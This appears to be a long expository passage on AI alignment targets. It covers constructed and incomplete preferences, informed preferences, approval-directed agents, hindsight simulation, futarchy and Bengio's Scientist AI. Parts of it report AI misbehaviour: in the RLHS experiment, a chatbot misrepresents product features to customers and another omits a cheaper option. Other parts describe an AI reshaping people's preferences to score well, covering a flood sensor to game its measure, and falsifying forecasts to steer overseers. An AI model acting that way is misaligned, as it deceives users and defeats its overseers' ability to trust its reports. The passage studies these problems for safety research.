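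Such preferences can cost a person money. Suppose he owns the long shot, values it at $5 and the safe bet at $3.80, and will buy or sell at those prices. When he has to choose between the two, he prefers the safe bet, so he swaps the long shot for it. He then sells the safe bet for $3.80 and buys back the long shot for $5. He now owns what he started with and has lost $1.20.

An AI that learned his preferences from his choices would rank the safe bet first, while one that learned them from the prices he put on the bets would rank the long shot first. More of the same data would only make each AI more confident in its ranking. Slovic later argued that people often have no existing ranking and construct a preference when asked.

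If the form of the question matters this much for a simple bet with known odds, it may matter more for a life of 500 years. People might well answer differently if a survey described the long-lived future as "the end of death from old age" than if it described it as "a country with almost no children".

The same problem affects the data that developers use to train language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion. They cite research from 1964 in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers. When they removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a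 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues think people have stable preferences in many simple comparisons, such as between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, and are most likely to construct preferences when a question is new, abstract or about values. Questions about unfamiliar futures are usually all three. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and under different wordings, to predict what the person does, and to fit with their related attitudes. A constructed one can still carry some information. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But if the answer changes with the order of the options on the screen, the AI should not learn from that change.

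### Pairs of outcomes that people cannot rank

A person could answer every question consistently and still have no preference between some outcomes. Standard utility theory rules this out with an axiom called *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann questioned whether even a perfectly rational person must satisfy it. He showed that, under certain technical conditions, a theory without completeness can still give each option $x$ a number $u(x)$ such that

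$$x \succ y \;\Rightarrow\; u(x) > u(y),$$

where $x \succ y$ means that the person prefers $x$ to $y$. The implication holds in only one direction, so a higher number does not always mean that she prefers the option.

The following table gives an example. Suppose a person accepts two ways of valuing futures, one that puts more weight on long life and one that puts more weight on new generations. She prefers one future to another only if it scores higher on both.

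| Future | Score if long life matters more | Score if new generations matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Long lives, few births | 10 | 4 |
| Long lives, few births, one more week of holiday a year | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| Ordinary lives, many births | 5 | 8 |
| Civilisation collapses | −100 | −100 |

She prefers any other future to collapse, and she would like the extra holiday, but she has no preference between long and ordinary lives. An AI that averages the two columns gives long lives 7 and ordinary lives 6.5, so it picks long lives. If it gives the first column a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7, long lives get 5.8 and ordinary lives get 7.1, so it picks ordinary lives. Both sets of numbers satisfy Aumann's condition because both agree with every preference she has, so the choice between long and ordinary lives depends on whoever chose the weights.

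The *small-improvement argument*, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has developed, is meant to show that she is not simply indifferent between long and ordinary lives. If she regarded the two futures as exactly equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better one. Adding a week of holiday improves the long-lived future, yet she still doesn't prefer it to ordinary lives, and it would be odd if a week's holiday could settle such a question. So she did not regard the two as equally good.

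Chang uses the argument to claim that two options can be "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equal. Other philosophers conclude that nobody can compare such options. A third view is that one option is better but the person doesn't know which. For example, someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is taller will still be unsure after a hiker adds a stone to one, even though one of the mountains is taller.

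This disagreement affects whether the AI can work out which future is better by the person's own standards. A sufficiently capable AI might do so if she merely doesn't know the answer, but not if her standards leave the question open. The small-improvement argument cannot by itself distinguish the two cases, since she would hesitate in both.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a more ordinary example of a person choosing between staying in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments in which people's choices showed incomplete preferences. Such gaps therefore occur in familiar choices too, though people have had less practice at closing them when the future is strange.

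### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot properly value some experiences until they have had them. Her main example is having a first child, and another is becoming a vampire. No description can teach people what such an experience is like. To choose by expected value, they would need to know how much they will value the life that follows, and Paul thinks they cannot know this by imagining it. Their values after the experience may also differ greatly from the ones they used to decide.

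One reply is that reports from people who have had the experience are evidence. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person can treat her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose that, of people like her, 70% value parenthood at 10 and 30% at −10. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so she should have a child if she values remaining childless at 3. Paul objects to leaving such a personal decision to statistics about strangers. She suggests that the person instead ask whether she wants to discover what her new life would be like.

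A government that plans for millions of people may have less reason to share this objection, because it already relies on statistics. An AI could collect far more statistics than a prospective parent could, and match them more closely to the people concerned. But nobody can report on an unprecedented future from experience. For example, nobody has lived for 500 years, and what centenarians say about their lives may not apply to a life that long.

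Even if reports existed, they would come from people whom the experience had changed. Paul's vampires may all say they love being vampires. If everyone who lived for 500 years came to approve of it, this could mean that long life is good or that people adapt to whatever happens. An AI that correctly forecast their approval would still have to decide how much that approval should count.

### Concepts that may not survive a better account of the world

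A preference can also fail because one of its concepts no longer applies. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an AI whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. The AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its world model may no longer contain them. Its forecasts have improved, but it can no longer tell whether it is achieving its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, from "ontology", the set of things that exist according to a world model.

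He proposes translating the old goal into the new model. Suppose $U$ gives the value of each state in the old model. A function $\phi$ estimates which state of the old model each state of the new one corresponds to, and the value of a new state is the average of $U$ over the matching old states. He chooses the $\phi$ that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what each action does and what the AI will see.

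In his example, an AI's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It models the corridor as having four positions, then discovers there are five. It can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A computer search for the best translation matched the two ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched the new middle position to the old second and third positions, with a probability of about one half each. The AI valued the right-hand end at 1 and everywhere else at 0, so its goal survived.

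The result is less clear if the AI had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. By de Blanc's figures, the new second position would have a value of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The designers had never considered a middle position, so the 0.5 comes from the translation, not from their preferences. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

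He notes that people face ontological crises too. For most of history, people were considered dead when their heart and breathing stopped for good. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible to keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working. It became unclear whether taking organs from such a patient would violate a preference such as "don't take organs from the living". In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed counting these patients as dead, and many countries came to accept this, but some people still reject it. The old concept of death didn't determine the new one, so people had to decide how to extend it. They might have to do the same with "person" or "death" if it became possible to copy a human mind onto a computer.

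An AI could help with each of these problems. It might predict how people will feel about an experience they have not had, or find the closest match for an old concept in a new theory. But if a person's preference depends on how the question is asked, or her values leave two futures unranked, she has no single preference for the AI to predict. The AI would then have to ask her to form one, form one for her, or find a way to act without one.

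### Acting on a partial ranking

An AI can use even an incomplete ranking to rule out some gambles. The person in the table has no preference between long and ordinary lives. Suppose a research programme would bring about the long-lived future with 90% probability and the collapse of civilisation with 10%. Its expected score is −1 in the first column and −6.4 in the second, while ordinary lives score 5 and 8, so she should reject the programme whichever column she relies on. If the risk of collapse is only 1%, the expected scores are 8.9 and 2.96. The programme then scores higher than ordinary lives in the first column but lower in the second, so her ranking doesn't settle the choice.

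The general rule is to take an action only if no other available action is better on every valuation the person accepts. The rule avoids outcomes that everyone recognises as disasters. Several actions may satisfy the rule, and the AI then has to choose between them in some other way.

Defenders of completeness object that incomplete preferences can leave an AI worse off by its own standards. Suppose an AI has option A and cannot rank it against option B. It might trade A for B, then trade B for A−, a slightly worse version of A that it also cannot rank against B. It would then have A− when it could have kept A. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the AI can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* relies on this reply, and on a more formal version by Sami Petersen,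 to argue that rational agents need not have complete preferences.

*Why Not Subagents?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that incomplete preferences lead to a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that is worse than another available plan by the agent's own preferences. One of its authors had argued the opposite four years earlier. His example was someone who won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It was hard to see how anyone could exploit this person, even though he has no consistent ranking of toppings.

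In an online exchange with Zhi-Xuan about the paper, the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen gave a numerical example of the objection. It concerns whether an AI shuts itself down, but the same numbers work for the medical research. Suppose people prefer long lives in good health to long lives in slightly worse health but cannot rank either against ordinary lives. An early test will show which kind of long life the treatment would produce, with a 90% chance of the healthier kind. An AI that treats the unranked options alike might flip a coin after the test to decide whether to use the treatment. The second row of the table shows the results if the AI instead commits in advance to withholding the treatment after every bad test result and after 44.4% of good ones.

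| Plan | Long lives in good health | Long lives in worse health | Ordinary lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin after the test | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Commit in advance | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The second plan is better because it only replaces worse health with good health. But under this plan the AI always chooses ordinary lives over long lives in worse health, as if people had ranked them that way. Gillen concluded that an AI that can make such commitments will tend to fill in the gaps in its preferences. Zhi-Xuan was not sure that this defeated Petersen's version of the rule, but noted that Thornley had acknowledged similar cases as a limitation of his own proposal.

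In this example, the gap in the AI's ranking doesn't harm the people affected, because they get more of what they want. They should worry more that a coin decides whether they live for 500 years. Gillen makes a related criticism of Petersen's rule. He says that if the AI chooses arbitrarily among acceptable plans just before it acts, designers who are happy with several complete rankings could pick one of them instead. A partial ranking can therefore keep an AI away from collapse without determining which good future it should bring about.

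### What people would want if they were informed

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a way to fill the gaps from a person's own point of view. In his 1986 account, what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

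The account concerns what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, not for himself. This matters because a leaflet explaining dehydration would be useful to the actual Lonnie but not to the informed Lonnie, who already knows all about it.

An AI could use this account to define its target. It would predict what people would want if they understood what each future was like, and rank futures by that rather than by what people now say about them. This would correct simple ignorance, as it does for Lonnie, and might remove some inconsistencies. For example, a person who saw that she had priced the long shot too high might lower her price.

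In 1994 David Sobel objected that nobody could have all the knowledge such an account requires. To compare two lives fully, the informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but knowing one life can make it impossible to know another. For example, part of what it is like to grow up in a traditional Amish community may be knowing little about any other way of living. Someone with vivid memories of life in a big city cannot have that experience. The informed person could instead live one life, record a verdict, forget that life and live the next. But the verdicts would come from different outlooks, and someone would have to decide how to compare a 7 from one with a 7 from another.

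Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the informed person might also have no authority over the actual one. Learning what thousands of lives are like would change someone's character. If the informed person cares about different things, it is unclear why the original person should accept her opinion any more than a stranger's. Full information also does not determine a single outlook for judging lives, because a person needs particular traits to appreciate particular lives. A very cautious person may never see what is good about an adventurous life, however many facts she has about it.

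Both objections are especially strong for the 500-year life. The informed person would have to live that life to know what it is like, and by the end her values might have little in common with those of the 40-year-old she was supposed to advise.

The AI could avoid some of these difficulties by predicting what a person would want after learning certain relevant facts, without assuming that she could ever know everything. If she reached the same view regardless of the order and wording of the facts, the AI could reasonably treat that view as hers. This would apply Ghafouri and colleagues' tests for genuine preferences to her predicted views. If different ways of informing her led to different views, she would have no single informed preference for the AI to follow.

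*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts informed preferences as a partial solution but argues that these don't cover cases where people's values really change. A person can take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or gradually adapt to living under oppression. The values she ends up with need not be better informed than those she began with. If the AI serves only her present values, it may steer how they develop. If it serves all her past, present and future values, it has to decide how much weight to give each.

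An AI can take advantage of such changes. Suppose 30% of people now favour the long-lived future, but 80% would favour it after ten years of the AI's advice. An AI that aims to satisfy their future preferences could score well by changing their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish an AI that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. People influence each other's preferences too, so the AI cannot avoid the problem by having no influence, and someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

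### An assistant that does not choose

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for an AI with a wide range of tasks. They propose that it meet the standards people set for its role, such as those of a good assistant. When someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her, without pretending to know which is better. In the medical research example, it would describe both programmes and let the public choose.

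They think developers already train AI systems roughly this way. People who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether it would make the world better. This is a judgment about how well the chatbot does a particular job, and people can often make it without ranking possible futures.

Their proposal rejects the last step of the original argument, because the AI can decline to supply a ranking when people have none. But declining isn't always neutral. If the AI manages the research budget and the public cannot agree on how to spend it, the money will still go somewhere, even if only to last year's programmes. The AI's description of a choice may also influence what people choose. And people who have never had an assistant that could change how long everyone lives may have no settled standards for how it should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want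 everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, which would give people a fair way to form a view together but would not ensure that they agree.

Other researchers have since taken up their criticism of preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead, which Smart and colleagues warn can reduce complex ideas to choices between two options. The sample covers only papers from 2016 to 2024, so it provides little evidence of whether the criticism has changed the field. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also endorses the case against treating alignment as preference matching. Ghafouri and colleagues are less radical. They would keep training AI systems on human preferences, but would first check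 whether people's answers express any preferences. Gillen told Zhi-Xuan that he found the paper's arguments strong, except those about rationality and complete preferences.

### Whether approval avoids the problem

An approval target appears to require much less of people. In his essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano argues that designers who give an AI a goal may have to settle questions before they are ready. An overseer who evaluates outcomes directly would, in principle, have to be able to judge the entire future of the universe. With an approval target, people can wait until a situation arises to decide how to handle it.

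This can be an advantage. By the time anyone can live for 500 years, some people may have lived for 150. They would know more about long life than anyone does now, and may have better concepts for describing it. An overseer today could approve a small trial and leave the larger decision to them.

The overseer can estimate the value of waiting without ranking the two futures. Suppose people will eventually find one future better than the other by 20 units, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If the AI picks one now, it will be wrong half the time, so it loses 10 units on average compared with waiting until people know. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay does less than 10 units of harm. But the overseer still has to judge how large the difference is likely to be and how bad the delay is, including the deaths of people whom the treatment could have saved.

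An AI with an outcome-preference target can also wait. Russell's assistant begins uncertain about what people value. If it expects them to learn more about their own values, it has a reason to keep both futures possible. But it would use its own forecast to decide how long to wait.

Waiting only helps if the decision can be postponed, and some actions settle distant questions long before anyone experiences the results. If the overseer approves of releasing a treatment that permanently prevents ageing, he cannot leave it to a later generation to decide whether ageing should exist. He approves of the release because of its distant effects, so he has to judge how good a long-lived future would be, just as an AI with an outcome-preference target does. If he has no preference about that future yet, he will construct one when he rates the action.

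Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to want wiser overseers. He says the overseer may change but the overseer's values will remain stable. His claim about values is easiest to accept if becoming wiser only corrects factual mistakes, as it does for Lonnie. If people's values also change, perhaps under the AI's influence, later overseers may approve of things the first one would have rejected, even though none of them has made a mistake.

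If people mostly judge actions by learned habits, as Shah thinks, approval might avoid the problem in another way. An overseer who judged like this would not need to judge how good distant futures would be. He could disapprove if the AI lied to the public about the treatment, even if he had no idea whether 500-year lives would be good.

But Shah adds that people do start predicting and rating consequences when they have to think about something new, as they are likely to with unfamiliar futures. His answer therefore works best when the action is familiar and only its results are strange, as when the action is lying, breaking a promise or taking control away from people. Choosing between two lines of research is familiar too, but ordinary habits don't favour either one.

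Shah was answering Ngo, who expected overseers to judge actions by their predicted outcomes because he thought a competitive AI would invent new strategies, and people would not know how good its individual actions were. Ngo said overseers might instead learn to recognise good steps of reasoning and reward those without considering their consequences, though he thought this would be very hard. Chai and colleagues later trained a forecasting model in a somewhat similar way, by grading its research before the outcomes were known. Their method can teach an AI to forecast a long-lived society more carefully, but it can't teach the AI whether anyone should want such a society.

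After Shah raised the point about habits, Ngo left the question open because he thought the answer depended on how overseers with AI help would work in practice. The two positions are compatible if overseers use habits to reject actions and valuations to choose among the rest. For example, an overseer could refuse every plan that involves deception and still have to decide between the two research programmes.

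If Hugh has no settled view, an AI with an approval target must predict a rating he has not yet formed. Even with a few hours to think, he might give long lives 0.8 if he first read about the diseases they would prevent, and 0.4 if he first read about the empty schools. Both ratings would be his own, and the AI could predict each perfectly. If the AI also writes the description Hugh reads, it decides which future he approves of.

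## Letting the AI forecast and the human judge

An overseer can also let the AI forecast what each action will lead to. She then decides for herself how good those outcomes would be and approves the action she rates highest.

In the reservoir example, she would use the AI's probability of a heavy storm in her own calculation. The table applies this to the three earlier cases. A flood costs 100, and the true chance of a heavy storm is 25%. Releasing water costs 10, except in case C, where it also floods the farms and costs 40.

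| Case | Her own forecast | Forecast she adopts from the AI | Loss she expects from holding | Loss she expects from releasing | Her choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 30 | 10 | Release | Release |
| B | 30% | 2% | 2 | 10 | Hold | Release |
| C | 5% | 30% | 30 | 40 | Hold | Hold |

In case A she benefits from the AI's rain gauges, and in case C she still counts the farms, which the AI would have left out. But in case B she replaces her good forecast with the AI's bad one, so she applies her own values to a wrong prediction.

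She could average the two forecasts instead, which gives 17.5%, 16% and 17.5% and leads to the right choice in all three cases. But averaging can also make a good forecast worse. If she forecasts 2% and the AI forecasts 15%, the average is 8.5% and she holds the water, although the AI's forecast alone would have led her to release it. She also has to make her own forecast before she sees the AI's, or the two won't be independent.

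Researchers have proposed several ways to divide forecasting and judging between the AI and the human. They differ in who makes the forecast, what the human sees before judging, and which mistakes she misses.

### Judging simulated consequences

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the method of Liang and colleagues, uses this division in training. A world model forecasts the result of a shopper's purchase, and an evaluator rates the chatbot's advice after seeing that forecast. Training then proceeds as in RLHF.

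In the main experiment, the chatbot had the prices and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer needed one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and preferred to pay less. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. Liang and colleagues call this score the true utility.

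The language model Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model during training. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used the one trained on immediate ratings. Each person rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and they could return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

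| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers' satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers' true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People's first rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(The first two rows are for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, and the others for one based on Llama-3-8B.)

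People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. This pleases customers who haven't yet seen the product, but it gets a bad rating once the evaluator sees the simulated purchase.

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to remove this incentive. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome if the simulator isn't given their conversation. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings.

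But the forecast in this experiment was easy, because the simulator only had to predict whether the chosen product had the required feature. A simulator for the reservoir would have to predict storms. If it made the mistake in case B, the evaluator would see a flood in one of every 50 simulations of holding the water, when the true rate is one in four. She would then teach the AI to hold the water, even if she valued each simulated flood correctly.

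Simulated hindsight can also hide the options that nobody chose. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight told him that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. He bought the $950 model and it met his requirement, so the result gave him no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also describe a version in which the evaluator sees all the information, which here would include the cheaper dishwasher. For the reservoir, this would mean simulating both holding and releasing water before every rating.

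The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the comparison between two courses of action is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a single step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This covers only what happens after the simulation stops. It does not cover mistakes within the simulation, which probably become more likely as it runs further ahead.

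The training feedback came from a language model rather than people. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of a majority of human participants in all ten scenarios. That is reassuring about shopping, where nearly everyone wants the product to do what they need, but it is weak evidence about outcomes on which people disagree.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

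With RLHS, somebody has to judge every simulated result. The AI could instead learn what a person values from her choices and use that to judge its own forecasts. But an operator who holds the water because he expects a light storm can look like someone who doesn't mind floods.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to tell the two apart. The AI shows a person two short recordings of events and asks which she prefers. The model assumes that she scores each recording by

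$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + F(s_T).$$

Here $r$ is how much she values each thing that happens in the recording, and $F(s_T)$ is her own estimate of the value of what will follow from the situation at the end of the recording. Her estimate can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy call the total the *bootstrapped return*.

Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, both score a release of water as −10 and a flood as −100. Ana puts the chance of a heavy storm at 25% and Ben puts it at 5%. They watch two recordings that stop just before the storm.

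| What happens in the recording | Value of what happens | Ana's estimate of what follows | Ana's score | Ben's estimate of what follows | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators release water | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Operators hold water | 0 | −25 | −25 | −5 | −5 |

Ana prefers the first recording and Ben the second, although they want the same things. A common model of such choices leaves out $F$, so an AI that used it would have to conclude that Ana likes releasing water. Another model includes forecasts but assumes they are correct. An AI that used it and knew the true chance was 25% would conclude that Ben cares much less about floods than Ana does.

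The AI can separate values from forecasts by showing Ana and Ben two recordings that end in the same situation. In the first, the operators hold the water, the town floods and the river returns to normal. In the second, they release the water and the river returns to normal without a flood. Each of them expects the same future after either recording, so $F$ cancels out. Both score the flood at −100 and the release at −10, so they both prefer the second recording. The AI can then attribute their disagreement about the shorter recordings to their different forecasts of the storm.

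A single choice shows only which recording a person prefers. To learn how strongly they prefer it, the AI needs to see many choices and assume that people choose the better recording more consistently when the difference is larger.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a person judges recordings in this way, then for any $r$ and $F$ that fit all her preferences, $r$ ranks possible futures correctly, even if her forecasts are wrong. One condition is that she thinks the events in a recording affect the future only temporarily. Someone who believes that a collapsed dam would leave a valley uninhabitable forever doesn't meet it. Adding imaginary situations to the model repairs some violations of the theorem's conditions, but the theorem's simplest form does not cover permanent disasters, where a mistaken valuation would matter most.

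The method was tested on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The AI recovered nearly the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the choices depended more on the estimates of the future, and faster when the recordings ended in the same place.

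No real person would answer 15,000 questions about a grid with 25 squares, though a neural network that generalised between similar situations might need fewer answers. The method also depends on how people judge recordings. Marklund and Van Roy find that their own model also fails if people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available and are wrong about which is best.

The recordings also have to include the outcomes people care about. Ana's and Ben's choices show how bad they think a flood is because they can watch a recording of one. No recording exists of a society in which people live for 500 years. If the AI made one up, Ana and Ben would be judging the AI's forecast of that society.

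When the method works, it improves how an AI with an outcome-preference target values outcomes, but the AI still makes the forecast. An AI that learned Ana's values perfectly but put the chance of a heavy storm at 2% would hold the water.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar division of work for governments, which he calls *futarchy*. His web page *Futarchy* lists versions going back to 2000. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) describes a version in which voters express what they want by electing representatives who oversee a measure of national welfare. The government adopts a policy if speculators in betting markets predict that it will raise that measure.

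On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a system that combines people's values and their information. He thinks it handles information badly, so he would replace that part and keep the voting on values.

Suppose a town runs its reservoir this way. Its voters decide that the measure falls by 10 for each release, by a further 30 if farms flood, and by 100 if the town floods. Before a storm, people can bet in two markets, one on what the measure will be if the operators hold the water and one on what it will be if they release it. The operators take the action with the higher predicted measure. The market for the other action then cancels its bets, and the remaining market pays out according to the measure's actual value.

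If traders put the chance of a heavy storm at 25%, the market prices will be about −25 for holding and −40 for releasing when the farms are at risk. The operators will hold the water, which is right for case C. In case B, an AI might push the price for holding up to −2. Someone who knows that a branch is covering the gauge can then make money by betting that the result will be worse. Her bets push the price back down towards −25, so her knowledge affects the decision even if she has no official role, whereas an overseer who adopted the AI's 2% would not have heard from her.

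The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans, so AIs could do much of the betting. People would still choose the measure, and traders who forecast badly would lose money and influence.

A market's prices are conditional forecasts, so they can still mislead in the same way as the reservoir's records, in which floods were more common after releases. Suppose traders expect the operators to release water only if the operators have secret information that a storm will be heavy. The price for releasing will then be low because a release would indicate a heavy storm, even if releasing water would help.

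The other weakness is the measure of welfare. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* suggests that the agencies measuring welfare should have enough redundancy and monitoring to deter most corruption. It also allows the measure to count actions that voters consider good or bad in themselves, such as breaking a promise. But if voters forget to include the farms, traders have no reason to consider them. A correct forecast of that incomplete measure then leads to the same choice as the AI's faulty valuation in case C.

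The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people can separate values from beliefs so easily. A voter may want national income in the measure only because she expects richer people to be happier. She thinks of this preference as a value, but it is partly a forecast, and no market will test that forecast unless the measure also includes happiness.

Prediction markets could be used to supervise both governments and AIs. MONA allows its overseer to consult one, but a reader of the post about MONA objected that the AI might then follow a strategy that no single human understood. Traders might correctly predict that the AI's actions would lead to whatever counted as a good outcome without knowing how they would do so. This could bring back the reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent.

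Suppose the reservoir's AI proposes covering the town's flood sensor. Traders who bet on the recorded measure only have to predict whether it would rise. It would, so the market would approve the plan. A human overseer who had to understand the plan would have asked what the cover was for, but a trader doesn't need to know. He could have noticed that the AI's strange proposals usually raise the measure.

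The reply to the reader conceded that individual humans might not understand a strategy approved by a market. Another participant said he would not use a market as an overseer because the reasons for its prices are often hard to determine. It would be safer to show an overseer the market's forecast but require her to understand the plan before approving it, though this would again exclude good strategies that she could not appreciate.

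### A forecaster with no goals of its own

If an overseer relies on an AI's forecasts, an AI that wants a particular decision for its own reasons could use a false forecast to get it. For example, an AI that wanted the operators to release water could report a 30% chance of a heavy storm when it believed the chance was 5%. The overseer would still judge how good or bad each outcome was, but the AI would have made the choice by misstating the odds.

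*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would forecast without pursuing goals. One part would develop theories to explain what it has observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A company or government could use the Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and people would decide how much risk to accept.

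The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads this work and founded the nonprofit LawZero to pursue it. LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. The plan is to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest design for the Scientist AI, which changes both the data and the training. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so if many websites claim that a dam is safe, it learns to write that the dam is safe. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that a certain website made the claim on a certain date. Whether the dam is safe would be a separate unknown, and the system would estimate its probability from all the evidence.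 Only direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs would go into the data as facts.

The system would learn to explain a fixed set of data, and its training would never reward it for what happened after people acted on its forecasts. By contrast, an AI rewarded whenever a storm passed without a flood could learn to exaggerate the danger, because frightened operators release more water.

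Even without such training, forecasts can still affect events. If the system expects the operator to heed its warning and release the water, it can truthfully tell her that a flood is unlikely, but she needs to know how likely a flood would be if she ignored the warning. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This also deals with self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote.

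In the 2026 design, the system also checks whether its answer could do harm. If $p$ is the predicted probability of harm when it answers and $p_0$ the probability when it stays silent, it withholds the answer if

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha.$$

The same check can apply to an action that another AI proposes. With natural logarithms and $\alpha = 1$, it would block an action that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, since the left-hand side is 1.65. It would allow one that raised the chance from 50% to 60%, where the left-hand side is 0.41. People would have to choose $\alpha$ and the list of harms carefully, because these express part of their valuation. The check doesn't weigh an action's benefits, so somebody has to do that separately.

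Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster by accident. To cause a disaster despite the check, the system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. In their view, very few possible systems would err in this way, and nothing in the training favours those that do. From this and some assumptions about training, they prove an upper limit on the chance of getting a dangerous forecaster, though the limit is only as reliable as the assumptions. They also specify what the data processing must achieve, but don't give a finished method for it.

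The argument covers deception but explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An honest system that did not know about the branch over the gauge could put the chance of a heavy storm at 2%. In case B, the operator would lose as much by trusting it as by trusting a dishonest system, though no one would be steering her mistakes in a particular direction.

It may also be hard to ensure that the system's factual statements mean what people think they mean. If every observation of a diamond in a vault came from a camera, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" would fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues rely on the broader pattern of evidence to determine the meaning. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio acknowledged that the approach does not fully solve the problem of eliciting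 latent knowledge. He claimed that the system might withhold what it knows but would not lie.

A forecaster without goals can also become part of a system that has them. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask it how to achieve something, carry out its answers and tell it the results. An overseer who asks it about 1,000 plans and picks the one with the best forecast is subject to the optimizer's curse, even if the forecaster is honest.

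Bengio now hopes to build agents this way deliberately. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could produce an agent with the same kind of guarantees. Wiblin, his interviewer, reports that critics think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system in which independent checks and operational controls would also limit what an AI can do.

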